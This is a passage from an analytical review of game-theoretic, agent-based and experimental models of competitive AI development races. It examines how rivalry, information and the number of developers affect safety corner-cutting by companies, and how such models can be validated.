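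The likely reason is that hubs collect payoffs from many races, so their neighbours tend to copy them. Using the payoffs in the table above, a hub whose 50 neighbours have all copied it earns 2,550 a round if they are safe and 1,530 if they are unsafe. Safe hubs therefore stay attractive to copy, while unsafe hubs earn less as their neighbours copy them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's payoff by its number of neighbours, the benefit of the network almost vanished.

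The researchers also made some players always play safe, starting with the best-connected players, or hubs. When the prize was near and safety was better for the group, converting the hubs sharply reduced unsafe play. When the prize was distant, converting only the largest hub usually made the whole population safe, even in cases where unsafe play would have given the players higher payoffs.

If five frontier AI developers all compete with one another, they have the same number of links and none of them is a hub in this sense, so the finding about hubs does not imply that regulators need only win over one leading company. One developer could be much richer than the rest, but when too few players in the simulations were permanently safe, Cimpeanu and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit by giving those players extra funding or speeding up their development. The finding about hubs may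 be more relevant to the thousands of smaller firms that build AI products.

Developers can also change the outcome by punishing or rewarding each other. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let safe players slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, though this also slowed the punisher somewhat. In the middle region, punishment reduced unsafe play even when it slowed both players equally. In the low-risk region, it also suppressed unsafe play if it slowed the rival enough and the punisher little, which Han and colleagues count as over-regulation. Rewarding safe rivals by speeding them up avoided that problem but was usually less effective in the middle region.

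The study therefore recommends rewards when the level of risk is unknown. That advice has the same weakness as the original finding about harm, because the low-risk region may not exist if we count payoffs over a whole race, and punishment would then not have that drawback. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, reports that sanctioning only those who break a voluntary commitment also reduces unsafe play in the middle region without over-regulating.

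Newer models in this tradition also include the people who use AI. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), users and AI creators form two populations, and members of each copy the more successful members of their own population. *Trust or Check?* (2026) finds that safe development gains the advantage only when the punishment for unsafe development is roughly as large as the cost of safety. Weak enforcement can therefore explain unsafe development even when no developer is trying to finish first. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, existing models still focus largely on winner-takes-all arms races, though real AI development need not work that way.

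### What missing data can justify

Han and colleagues argue that theoretical models are necessary because data on the AI race are hard to get. They cite the Collingridge dilemma, which says that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is widely used. A lack of data is a good reason to explore possibilities with a model, but a much weaker reason to base policy on it, because the right policy depends on which region the industry is in. Identifying the region requires estimates of the speed advantage $s$ and the risk $p_r$, which are among the missing data. Han and colleagues accept that regulators would need to know both.

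The argument also treats two kinds of missing data as one. Nobody can measure how often careless development of a technology that doesn't exist yet leads to disaster. But a company could disclose how long it tested its last system and whether it cut the test short after a rival's launch. The Collingridge dilemma is about the effects of a technology, so it doesn't justify researchers doing without evidence about how developers behave.

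### Growing a pattern and explaining it

Agent-based modellers' best-known account of explanation comes from Joshua Epstein's *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science* (1999). Epstein argued that to explain a social pattern, one should show how agents following simple rules could produce it. His motto was that if you didn't grow a pattern, you didn't explain its emergence. This makes growing a pattern necessary for explaining it but not sufficient, and Epstein called rules that grow the pattern a candidate explanation. Enthusiasts often make the stronger claim that growing a pattern explains it.

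The usual objection is that many sets of rules can produce the same pattern. The model by Han and colleagues illustrates this. Suppose we remove the prize, the speed advantage and the chance of being found out, but leave the other numbers unchanged. A safe developer then earns 1 a round whatever its rival does, and an unsafe one earns $2(1 - p_r)$. At a setback risk of 0.4, unsafe play earns 1.2 and spreads through the population. Every developer ends up cutting corners because safety costs money, even though there is no race. An observer who saw only this outcome could not tell whether the original model or the altered one was correct.

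The objection applies to parameter values as well as rules. *Large Population Models* (2025) notes that several sets of values may fit the same observed data. Finding one set that fits therefore does not show that it is the right one.

In *Generative Explanation and Individualism in Agent-Based Simulation* (2013), the philosophers Caterina Marchionni and Petri Ylikoski share Woodward's view of explanation, so they consider it useful to generate a pattern in a simulation because the modeller can then change one part and trace the effects. In their view, generating the pattern does not by itself explain it, and researchers still need real-world evidence to determine which of the possible mechanisms was at work.

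Their reply suggests testing the example by making the prize smaller. This can change behaviour a great deal in the race version, but it has no effect if developers play unsafe only because safety costs money. With the original numbers and a setback risk of 0.6, reducing the prize from 10,000 to 100 cuts the payoff for being unsafe against a safe rival from 60.5 to about 1.1. Two safe developers would get 1.5 each at the smaller prize, so universal safety would be an equilibrium.

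### How to check an agent-based model

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) notes that agent-based emergence "alone does not validate a model". Validation checks a model against evidence not used to build or fit it. Modellers have developed several methods for this, each of which guards against a different mistake.

Modellers can narrow down the possible explanations by checking whether a model matches several patterns at once, which the ecologist Volker Grimm and his colleagues call pattern-oriented modelling. Many models could produce an industry that neglects safety, but fewer could also produce shorter tests when rivals are close behind, longer tests when they fall back, and no change when a competitor in an unrelated market launches a product. A model in which customers cannot judge safety might match the general neglect, but nothing in it would make the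 length of tests depend on how close rivals are. The patterns need to be independent, since three measures of the same hasty launch would add little to one.

Out-of-sample tests hold back some of the evidence when a model is fitted. A modeller could fit a race model to launches up to the end of 2024, fix every rule and parameter, and then predict how testing times changed in 2025 and 2026. This prevents the modeller from adjusting the model until it gives the right answer. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) uses a similar precaution within simulations, where researchers calibrate and freeze the baseline world before testing any candidate rule of behaviour.

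The test must also measure the same quantity that the model predicts. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an evolutionary race model that predicts a fall in unsafe play from 98 per cent at medium risk to 1.9 per cent at high risk. A pilot with a language model did not reproduce the fall. The paper does not treat this as a failed test, because the model predicts how common strategies become after selection and mutation, while the pilot recorded individual decisions. The same problem would arise in comparing the model's predictions with the experiment on human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, or with records of real companies.

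Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result depends on each input. *An Adaptive, Data-Integrated Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Explainable and Contestable Policy Design* (2025) mentions two common techniques. Morris screening changes one input at a time from many starting points to find out which inputs matter. Sobol indices divide the variation in the output among the inputs and their interactions. Neither technique tests an assumption that stays the same in every run. Han and colleagues varied the strength of copying, the number of competitors and who suffers from a setback, but they assumed copying and payoffs per round in every run.

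*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent simulation of AI companies, illustrates both the value and the limits of such checks. It simulates six AI companies over 40 monthly rounds, together with an evaluator, a regulator, the media, funders and 51 groups of customers. Each company divides its budget between research, safety and product development. The simulation tests what happens when evaluators keep their benchmark questions private. In runs where language models made the main decisions, the gap between benchmark scores and customer satisfaction shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened on three.

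Dave and colleagues rate each structural assumption as calibrated, anchored to evidence or stipulated. When they replaced the language models with fixed rules, the change went in the same direction as before on 12 of the 13 benchmarks. This suggests that the result does not depend on how the companies plan. But, as the paper acknowledges, this agreement cannot show that the scoring is realistic, because both versions calculate scores in the same way. Changing the initial set of benchmarks also changed the result for two of the three benchmarks where the gap had widened.

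The paper does not test the model against new real-world data, and it states that the model "predicts no real market". The model also leaves out the internal tests developers use to decide whether a system is safe to release, so it cannot explain why a developer shortened those tests, even though the companies in the model compete and choose how much to spend on safety.

In one of its example runs, the leading company loses 36 percentage points of market share in a single round because of a critical incident, and never fully recovers. The run reflects only one sequence of chance events, so it is weak evidence that the market punishes carelessness. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) cites earlier work that warns against judging a model from a single run.

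To check that results don't depend on details of the code, another team can rewrite the program from its published description and see whether it gets the same results. In 2003, Bruce Edmonds and David Hales did this with a well-known model in which agents cooperate with others who carry similar markers. They found that the cooperation depended on details that had seemed minor, including how the program chose between agents with equal scores. Cimpeanu and colleagues partly checked the original race model when their simulations of a fully connected population reproduced its regions. But the two papers share several authors and use the same copying rule, so a separate team using a different account of how companies learn would provide a stronger test.

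## Comparing models with one another and fitting them to numbers

Several teams have built race models independently of Han and colleagues, using different simplifications. If their models reach the same conclusion, that conclusion may depend on rivalry itself rather than on any one team's simplifications. Philosophers call this comparison robustness analysis. A modeller can also calibrate a single model by setting its parameters so that its output matches chosen target numbers.

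### Agreement among false models

Robustness analysis comes from population biology. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, advised biologists to study a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. He called a result a robust theorem if the models shared a core assumption and all gave that result.

The philosopher Michael Weisberg illustrates this with a pesticide that kills both an insect pest and its predator. In the simplest model, the number of pests depends on how fast predators die, and the number of predators depends on how fast pests multiply. The pesticide makes predators die faster and pests multiply more slowly, so it leaves more pests and fewer predators. The result still holds if the model also limits how many pests the land can feed. Weisberg recommends identifying the structure that such models share and then looking for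 conditions under which the result fails.

Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni applied the idea to economics. They distinguish assumptions that describe the causes at work from tractability assumptions, which economists make only to solve the equations. Economists often replace one tractability assumption at a time and check whether the result changes. If it doesn't, they can be more confident that the result follows from the causes.

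Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement among models is not evidence about the world. If we knew that one of the models was true, whatever they all implied would also be true. But if we know that they are all false, or have no idea whether any is true, it is unclear why we should believe what they all imply, since they might imply it only because they share a mistake.

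*A Response to Orzack and Sober* (Levins 1993) separates each model into a core that all the models share and a part that varies. If the core implies the result when combined with each version of the varying part, and those versions cover every possibility, then the core alone implies the result, and any evidence for the core is evidence for the result. *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics* (2006) also defends robustness analysis, calling it a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough".

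Orzack and Sober seem right that agreement alone can't show that a result holds for real developers. But as Levins's reply explains, we can use agreement to work out what we need evidence of. In practice, modellers never cover every possibility. For example, every race model discussed so far assumes that a developer can get ahead by doing less on safety. If safety work made AI products so much more reliable that it helped developers win, all of these models could agree and still be wrong.

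### Does knowing more about rivals make a race more dangerous?

The most surprising result in Armstrong and colleagues' report is that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other. In the version described earlier, each team knows its own capability and its rivals'. The report also considers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know no team's capability, including their own.

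If two teams don't know anyone's capability and both choose safety level $s$, either team can raise its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$ by cutting its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Each extra win is worth $es$ to it. But it would have won half the time anyway, and the added risk in those wins lowers its expected payoff by $\varepsilon/2$. The gain and loss balance at $s = \mu/(2e)$, so both teams choose that level, or complete safety if that number is above 1. If each team knows its own capability $c$, it instead chooses $c/(1+e)$, up to a maximum of 1.

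With $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, the risk of disaster is zero when teams know nothing about capabilities, 33 per cent when each knows only its own, and 42 per cent when each knows both. Teams that know only their own capability cut corners when it is low, so the winner is careless only if both teams are weak. When teams know both capabilities, the winner is careless whenever the two are close, even if both are very high.

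Armstrong and his co-authors found that public knowledge can, as an exception, be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and differences in capability matter little. With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 0.5$, for instance, the risk is 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if capabilities are public.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. In their model, a team whose score is higher by $d$ wins with probability

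$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-md)}.$$

The number $m$ measures how decisive the race is. At $m = 0$ a coin toss decides the winner, and as $m$ grows the race approaches Armstrong's, in which the developer with even the slightest advantage wins. In this model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Information about rivals can reduce or increase the danger, because rivals that learn they are far apart compete less, while rivals that learn they are close cut corners on safety.

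We can see why decisiveness matters by taking two teams that are exactly level and know it. With these payoffs, each chooses a safety level of $2/(em)$, capped at 1. When enmity $e$ is 1, they choose complete safety (1) at $m = 2$, 0.5 at $m = 4$ and 0.2 at $m = 10$, and they take no precautions in Armstrong's limit. A little luck in the race therefore removes the worst case, in which two level teams both give up on safety.

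Luck also lets a careless laggard win sometimes. If one team leads by 0.5, with enmity at 1 and $m = 4$, the leader chooses a safety level of about 0.72 and the laggard 0.38, and the laggard wins about a third of the time. Even so, the overall risk is about 40 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in Armstrong's race with the same lead.

The combined effect depends on how decisive the race is. In a preliminary version of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), simulations with $\mu = 1.44$ and $e = 0.9$ show that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when $m$ is above about 6. This is a borderline example, though, because at those values of $\mu$ and $e$ Armstrong's formulas give a risk of about 49.5 per cent whether knowledge is public or private.

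Armstrong's claim that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge therefore depends on an idealisation. His claim that complete ignorance is safest still holds in the draft for any value of $m$, but it is less useful because it applies only when developers don't know how good their own systems are.

The draft also drops the assumption that the loser's system is harmless. If the loser's carelessness adds to the risk, the race usually becomes more dangerous, because losers tend to have taken fewer precautions than winners and because each team has less reason to be careful when part of the risk depends on the other. The draft gives a specific result for the case when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, enmity is 1, and both teams' precautions count equally. Each team then chooses half the safety it would have chosen if only the winner's precautions mattered,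 provided that level was below the maximum.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* appears to reach the opposite conclusion to Armstrong's. In one version of its model, firms see a rival's progress only after a lag, when the rival deploys it. The longer the lag, the larger the lasting lead a firm can gain by racing in secret.

In the earlier example, where pacing and racing were both equilibria at yearly hazards between 0.05 and 0.10, the longest lag at which pacing is still possible rises from about ten and a half months at a hazard of 0.06 to about six years at 0.09. It rises because the more dangerous racing is, the longer a secret lead must last to be worthwhile. Above 0.10, pacing is possible however long the lag. A rule requiring AI companies to reveal their internal progress would therefore help most when the danger was only just large enough to make pacing attractive.

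These results are compatible because the models deal with different kinds of knowledge. Armstrong's teams learn how close the race is and then make one choice, so they can't use the information to enforce an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival is keeping to its pace and can respond. An outside evaluator stationed at an AI company could reveal both. To predict the effect on safety, we would need to know whether developers mainly used the evaluator's reports to judge how close the race was or to check that their rivals were holding back.

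### Do more developers mean more danger?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams always increases the risk if capabilities are public or completely unknown. If each team knows only its own capability, the effect depends on how widely capabilities vary, which is measured by $\mu$. With enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19 to 44 per cent when $\mu = 2$, but lowers it from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent when $\mu = 6$. When $\mu = 6$, only unusually weak teams skimp on safety, and the best of five teams is very unlikely to be weak.

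Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more firms mean more risk, but they assume that the firms share a fixed pool of resources. That assumption fits the breakup of a large AI company well, but it is a poor fit for a new company that brings its own investors and chips.

Gan models that second situation, giving each developer its own computing power. In his main version, each developer puts more of it into research as rivals are added. But this version keeps the industry's total hazard the same for a given research share, so each developer's system becomes less dangerous when another developer enters. Gan does this to isolate the strategic effect, and says this version doesn't estimate the physical risk from adding a real developer. When he keeps the hazard from each system fixed, the pressure to hurry peaks at three developers and then declines. Total risk still rises in all the cases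 he calculates, up to five developers, because the number of dangerous systems grows.

| Question | Model | Result | Main assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does knowing more about rivals increase danger? | Armstrong and colleagues | Usually | The slightest advantage wins, and teams choose only once |
| | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Only in some races, mainly decisive ones | Luck also affects who wins |
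| | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | No, it helps firms to pace | Firms can react to a rival that speeds up |
| Do more developers increase danger? | Armstrong and colleagues | Usually, but not if teams know only their own capability and it varies widely | Each new team has a random capability |
| | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Yes | Firms divide a fixed pool of resources |
| | Gan | Yes in total, but each developer may slow down | Each new developer brings its own computing power |

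In the exceptions for the number of developers, individual care and total risk move in the same direction as developers are added. In Armstrong's exception, a team with a given capability takes less care when it has more rivals, but the total risk falls because the winner is more capable. In Gan's second version, each developer slows down once there are more than three, but the total risk rises. So neither "each developer becomes less careful" nor "the industry becomes more dangerous" holds in every model, and evidence for one would not establish the other. If an investigator found that testing got shorter as companies entered the market, that would be evidence about individual care. To judge the total risk, the investigator would still need to know how capable and dangerous the new companies' systems were.

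### A race that takes 18 months

Gan's November 2026 paper goes further than the others by quantifying the effect of competition. It models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers devotes a constant share of its computing power to making AI more capable and 5 per cent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

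Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems. Gan combines these effects in the value of a month, $V$, which is how much the cumulative hazard falls if takeoff lasts one month longer. A cumulative hazard of $H$ corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of $1 - e^{-H}$. If the probability is 75 per cent and $V$ is 8.3 per cent a month, one more month lowers the probability to about 73 per cent.

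Developer $n$ wants to maximise

$$e^{-\bar{H}} \times e^{-rT_n} \times (B + p_n\Pi).$$

The first factor is the chance that no developer causes a catastrophe, where $\bar{H}$ is the average of the cumulative hazards along the developers' paths. The second discounts the payoff at rate $r$ over the $T_n$ months until developer $n$ arrives. The last contains $B$, which every surviving developer keeps, and a prize $\Pi$, which developer $n$ wins with probability $p_n$. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by $e^{\kappa}$, so $\kappa$ measures how sensitive the contest is to speed.

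Arriving a month earlier is worth $r$ because of discounting. It is also worth $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$ because of better odds, where $N$ is the number of developers and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value. But each developer counts only $1/N$ of the hazard it adds, since it ignores the losses to its rivals. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if $V/N$ is at least as large as the sum of the two gains, which means

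$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. With three developers, $r$ at 0.25 per cent a month, $\kappa = 0.075$ and $\pi = 0.5$, it is 0.75 plus 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every developer, none can gain a head start and the industry takes the whole hazard into account, so another month is worthwhile whenever $V$ is at least $r$.

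Racing developers put 50 per cent of their computing power into research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months. Under the common rule, they put in only 0.06 per cent and take 69 months. The period is less than four times as long because computing power in the model doubles every six months, and so grows nearly three-thousandfold over the 69 months.

### How much of the danger is due to the contest?

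The racing hurdle is higher than the common rule's because of the contest for the prize and because each developer ignores most of the hazard it adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality. He removes these causes separately and together:

| Causes left in the model | Hurdle, % a month | Research share, % | Probability of catastrophe, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.3 | 50 | 75 |
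| Hazard externality only | 0.75 | 0.33 | 12 |
| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1 | 33 |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06 | 6 |

Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. But removing the hazard externality first lowers the probability to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 per cent of the total reduction.

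The order matters because the causes multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of its hazard behaves as if every benefit of speed were three times as large, including the benefit of better odds. Making it count the whole hazard therefore reduces the contest's part of the hurdle from 7.5 to 2.5, even if the contest itself is unchanged. Gan also gives the average of the two orders, 65 per cent, but no fact about the race makes the average the right answer. On Woodward's account of explanation, both 91 and 39 per cent are informative, because they are the effects of the same intervention under different conditions.

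This is a useful warning for anyone who asks what proportion of carelessness in AI development is due to competition, because there may be no single answer even when the model is perfectly known. A better question is what would happen if a particular policy weakened competition and changed nothing else.

### Why 94 per cent is not a finding about the industry

Gan also attributes to the contest about 94 per cent of the gap between the racing hurdle and the common rule's hurdle. The gap is about 8 (8.3 minus 0.25), of which the contest accounts for 7.5. This share follows almost entirely from the way he fits the model, so it hardly measures how strongly competition drives AI companies.

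As mentioned earlier, he fits the contest to an assumed research share of one half. His assumptions about hazard imply that $V$ is 8.3 per cent a month at that share, so the racing hurdle must be 8.3 too. Discounting and the hazard externality provide 0.75, which leaves 7.5 for the contest. The contest's share of the gap is therefore

$$\frac{V - Nr}{V - r},$$

which contains no information about how strongly companies actually compete. Gan says this himself: "The marginal share is set largely by the calibration target." He adds that neither the 94 nor the 91 per cent is an estimate for the industry.

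The method thus treats the contest as a residual, assigning to it whatever the model's other causes don't explain, including the effects of any cause the model omits. If real developers hurried because they needed revenue to pay for their data centres, for example, the method would attribute their hurry to the prize for being first.

Optimism about risk is an especially important omission, because the model assumes that developers know the true hazard. $V$ at the 50 per cent share is proportional to the cumulative hazard. If developers believed that the probability of catastrophe was 25 per cent, $V$ would be 1.7 and the formula would attribute 66 per cent of the gap to the contest instead of 94. If they believed it was 10 per cent, $V$ would be 0.63, which is below the 0.75 that discounting and the hazard externality already provide. They would then exceed the assumed speed even if there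 were no prize for being first. Fear of losing to a rival and a belief that the danger is small could therefore lead to the same behaviour.

Gan describes the risk numbers as judgments. He takes the 18 months, the three companies and the 75 per cent from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same example is his source for the assumption that stricter safety rules would cut the risk to 40 per cent, which determines how quickly safety knowledge accumulates in the model. He assumes the discount rate, the size of the prize and the growth of computing power.

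Fitting one research share also can't separate $\kappa$ from $\pi$, because only their product affects the hurdle. The same fit implies that a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds by 2.5 if the prize is half of the industry's value, and by six if the prize is a quarter.

The exercise therefore fails the first of the four questions as an explanation of real behaviour. Nobody has measured the 50 per cent research share during a takeoff period, because no such period has been observed. The strength of the contest is supposed to explain this share, but its value was derived by assuming the share.

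### Where the fit fails

If the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of $\kappa$ makes 50 per cent research an equilibrium. A shorter period concentrates the same total hazard in fewer months, so each month spent with dangerous systems is worse and a developer gains more by getting through them quickly. With a nine-month period, $V$ peaks when research takes 16 per cent of computing power, then falls. A developer whose rivals chose 50 per cent would do better to slow almost to a halt or go as fast as it could.

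Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months, so the fit breaks down inside the range given by the group that supplied its targets. But the contest still matters. If $\kappa$ stays at 0.075, developers facing a nine-month period put 95 per cent of their computing power into research, the most the model allows. Removing the contest first still achieves 91 per cent of the common rule's reduction in risk.

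The fit also fails when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, and here the contest does become unnecessary. As the assumed probability falls from 25 to 15 per cent, the reduction from removing the contest first falls from 69 to 35 per cent of the total, and it reaches zero at about 11.8 per cent. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 per cent. He argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. That seems reasonable, but readers could still easily disagree about whether the contest is the main cause.

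### What the exercise still shows

The racing hurdle doesn't depend on the fitted numbers, and it shows which kinds of policy could slow this race. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026, for instance, covers safety controls and audits, so it doesn't change any term in the hurdle. Gan concludes that it would not slow the developers in his model. That conclusion doesn't depend on whether $\kappa$ is 0.075, but it does depend on whether the model has the right causes.

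The model's result on openness also differs from those compared above. If every developer published its research findings immediately and all built on the same work, none could get ahead. Each would also bear the full hazard of the shared system, so in the model they would slow to the common rule's pace. Publishing shares the capability itself, whereas Armstrong's teams learn only who has it. Real publications would help less, because developers could delay them or keep some findings secret.

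Models differ on how rivals respond when one developer holds back. UChicago Harris, describing the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, says that competitors should slow down in response to a credible commitment to caution. In Gan's model with $N$ developers, rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down if $\Pi/B$, the ratio of the prize to what each survivor keeps anyway, is above $N(N-2)$, and by speeding up if it is below. With two developers, the rival always slows down. With three, the ratio must be above 3, and Gan's chosen values make it exactly 3. A much larger restraint does slow the rivals in his example. If one developer cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the others cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and risk falls by 27 per cent as much as it would under a common rule.

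Putting numbers on a model also helps distinguish assumptions that would otherwise look alike. Gan and Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same formula for the contest. If dropping every precaution saves six months, as in the earlier example for Armstrong's model, Gan's $\kappa$ corresponds to $m = 0.45$. Two evenly matched teams in Emery-Xu's model would then be completely safe, while Gan's developers run a 75 per cent risk. This is mainly because six months of precautions makes a team completely safe in Emery-Xu's model, whereas in Gan's even a year's delay for everyone only reduces the risk to 47 per cent. It is therefore at least as important to measure how much safer a developer could become by taking an extra month as how much it gains by being first.

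A real test would estimate the contest without using the research share. An investigator could measure how much market share companies gained by releasing a system a few months before their rivals released comparable ones, calculate the research share that the model implies, and compare it with the companies' accounts. The estimate would have to be precise, because halving $\kappa$ reduces the predicted research share from 50 to 8 per cent, and doubling it raises the share to the 95 per cent maximum.

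## Experiments with human participants

Gan could estimate how strongly developers compete only by assuming how they behave. An experimenter can instead set the payoffs and watch what people do, so experiments are the most direct test of whether people respond to a race as the models imply. Companies, however, might respond differently.

### A race between pairs of strangers

The experiment closest to the AI race models is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also led the work on the evolutionary model described earlier. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

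Each participant acted for a company seeking "technological supremacy" and played one race against one other person. In each round, both players chose at the same time between SAFE, which moved a player one step, and UNSAFE, which moved a player 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice and position. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

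Unsafe play also earned 1.4 points more per round, whatever the rival did. But it raised the chance of a setback at the end, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. This chance was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, someone who played unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of a setback. Only players who won or tied could suffer one.

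Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose UNSAFE 55.8 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent when it was 90 per cent. With samples of this size, a true reduction in unsafe play of more than about six percentage points at the higher risk is unlikely.

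Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent treatment after seeing that participants had not behaved as their original model predicted. Unsafe play was more common in this treatment, at 64 per cent, and the difference from each of the other treatments was statistically significant in a simple comparison. But they ran the treatments on different dates, with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of participants in the 10 per cent treatment, 23 per cent in the 60 per cent treatment and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent treatment. In regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between treatments were no longer significant.

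### Three different games

Changing the maximum risk also changed which game people were playing. If each player either always plays safe or always plays unsafe, the expected points over a nine-round race are:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

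When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, unsafe play is better for each player and slightly better for the pair, so two people who both choose it lose nothing through their rivalry. At 60 and 90 per cent, the payoffs form an assurance game. They form a prisoner's dilemma only between about 13 and 51 per cent, and none of the treatments falls in that range.

The two assurance games also require very different amounts of trust. When the maximum risk is 60 per cent, playing safe is better only for someone who is at least 68 per cent sure that the rival will too, whereas 3 per cent is enough when the maximum risk is 90 per cent. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent should therefore have made safe play much more attractive, yet participants played unsafe just as often.

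The table leaves out the tempting option of playing unsafe once. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins a nine-round race by half a step, and, as in Armstrong's model, even the smallest lead wins the whole prize. Even at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, one unsafe move carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so it is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for always playing safe.

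Domingos and Han therefore add two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one opening with SAFE and the other with UNSAFE. With all four strategies available, constant unsafe play is the equilibrium outcome at 10 and 60 per cent. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both players to open safe and copy each other, so neither ever plays unsafe. Equilibrium theory thus predicts that unsafe play falls from 100 per cent to zero between 60 and 90 per cent, but the experiment found no change over that range.

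The equilibrium at 90 per cent partly depends on an odd rule that exempts the losing player from setbacks. A player who starts safe against a constantly unsafe rival, then copies it, stays half a step behind and loses, but still keeps about 16.6 points. Matching the rival from the start is worth only 6.8, so a player can do better by losing on purpose. Real developers could not count on this exemption, because a lagging company's careless system can fail too.

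### Did falling behind make people less careful?

After the registered predictions failed, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices from the second round on. The clearest was that people tended to play unsafe after their rival had. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for the rival's last move is 0.607 ($p = 0.002$). For someone in an average race position who had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival multiplies the odds of playing unsafe by about 1.8, which raises a 50 per cent chance to 65 per cent. People who played unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to do so later, but that coefficient, 0.217, is not significant at the usual threshold.

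The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. The coefficient for being one step further ahead is −0.296 ($p = 0.048$), which would lower a 50 per cent chance of unsafe play to 43 per cent. It falls to −0.238 in size and is not significant ($p = 0.113$) if the regression leaves out each person's opening move. The −0.296 also applies only when both players have just played safe. Adding the interaction terms gives about −0.08 when only the rival has just played unsafe, +0.17 when only the player has, and +0.21 when both have. The last estimate suggests that people who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose UNSAFE again after both had done so. Some of these combined effects could easily be zero, but they do not support a general rule that falling behind makes people less careful.

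Race position is also hard to separate from past behaviour. A player's lead is half the difference between the two players' numbers of unsafe moves, so the player who is ahead has made more of them. People who prefer unsafe moves will tend to be ahead and to keep making them, which could hide a real effect of falling behind. Controlling for the opening move only partly solves this problem.

Even a clear effect of position need not come from fear of the rival, because a player who cared only about money would also be more careful when safely ahead. Someone who is sure to lose can't suffer a setback and gains 1.4 points from each unsafe move. Someone who is sure to win a nine-round race at a maximum risk of 90 per cent gains the same 1.4 points but loses about 11 expected points with each unsafe move.

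The results also depend on the statistical model. In Domingos and Han's preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.282 and is not significant ($p = 0.057$), and neither is race position ($p = 0.064$). They warn that their main findings are exploratory and that the coefficients are only associations, because each player's last move was itself a response to everything before it.

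Their data would allow a better test. The instructions told participants that the pairing was random, and nobody could see their rival's first choice before making their own, so whether a participant's rival opened with SAFE or UNSAFE was nearly random. Comparing the second-round choices of participants whose rival opened with SAFE and those whose rival opened with UNSAFE would approximate the kind of intervention Woodward requires. A difference would mean that one player's carelessness had caused the other's, but the race might still not be responsible. As Domingos and Han point out, people also copy their partners in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which have no finish line and no prize for being ahead.

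### A model fitted after the results

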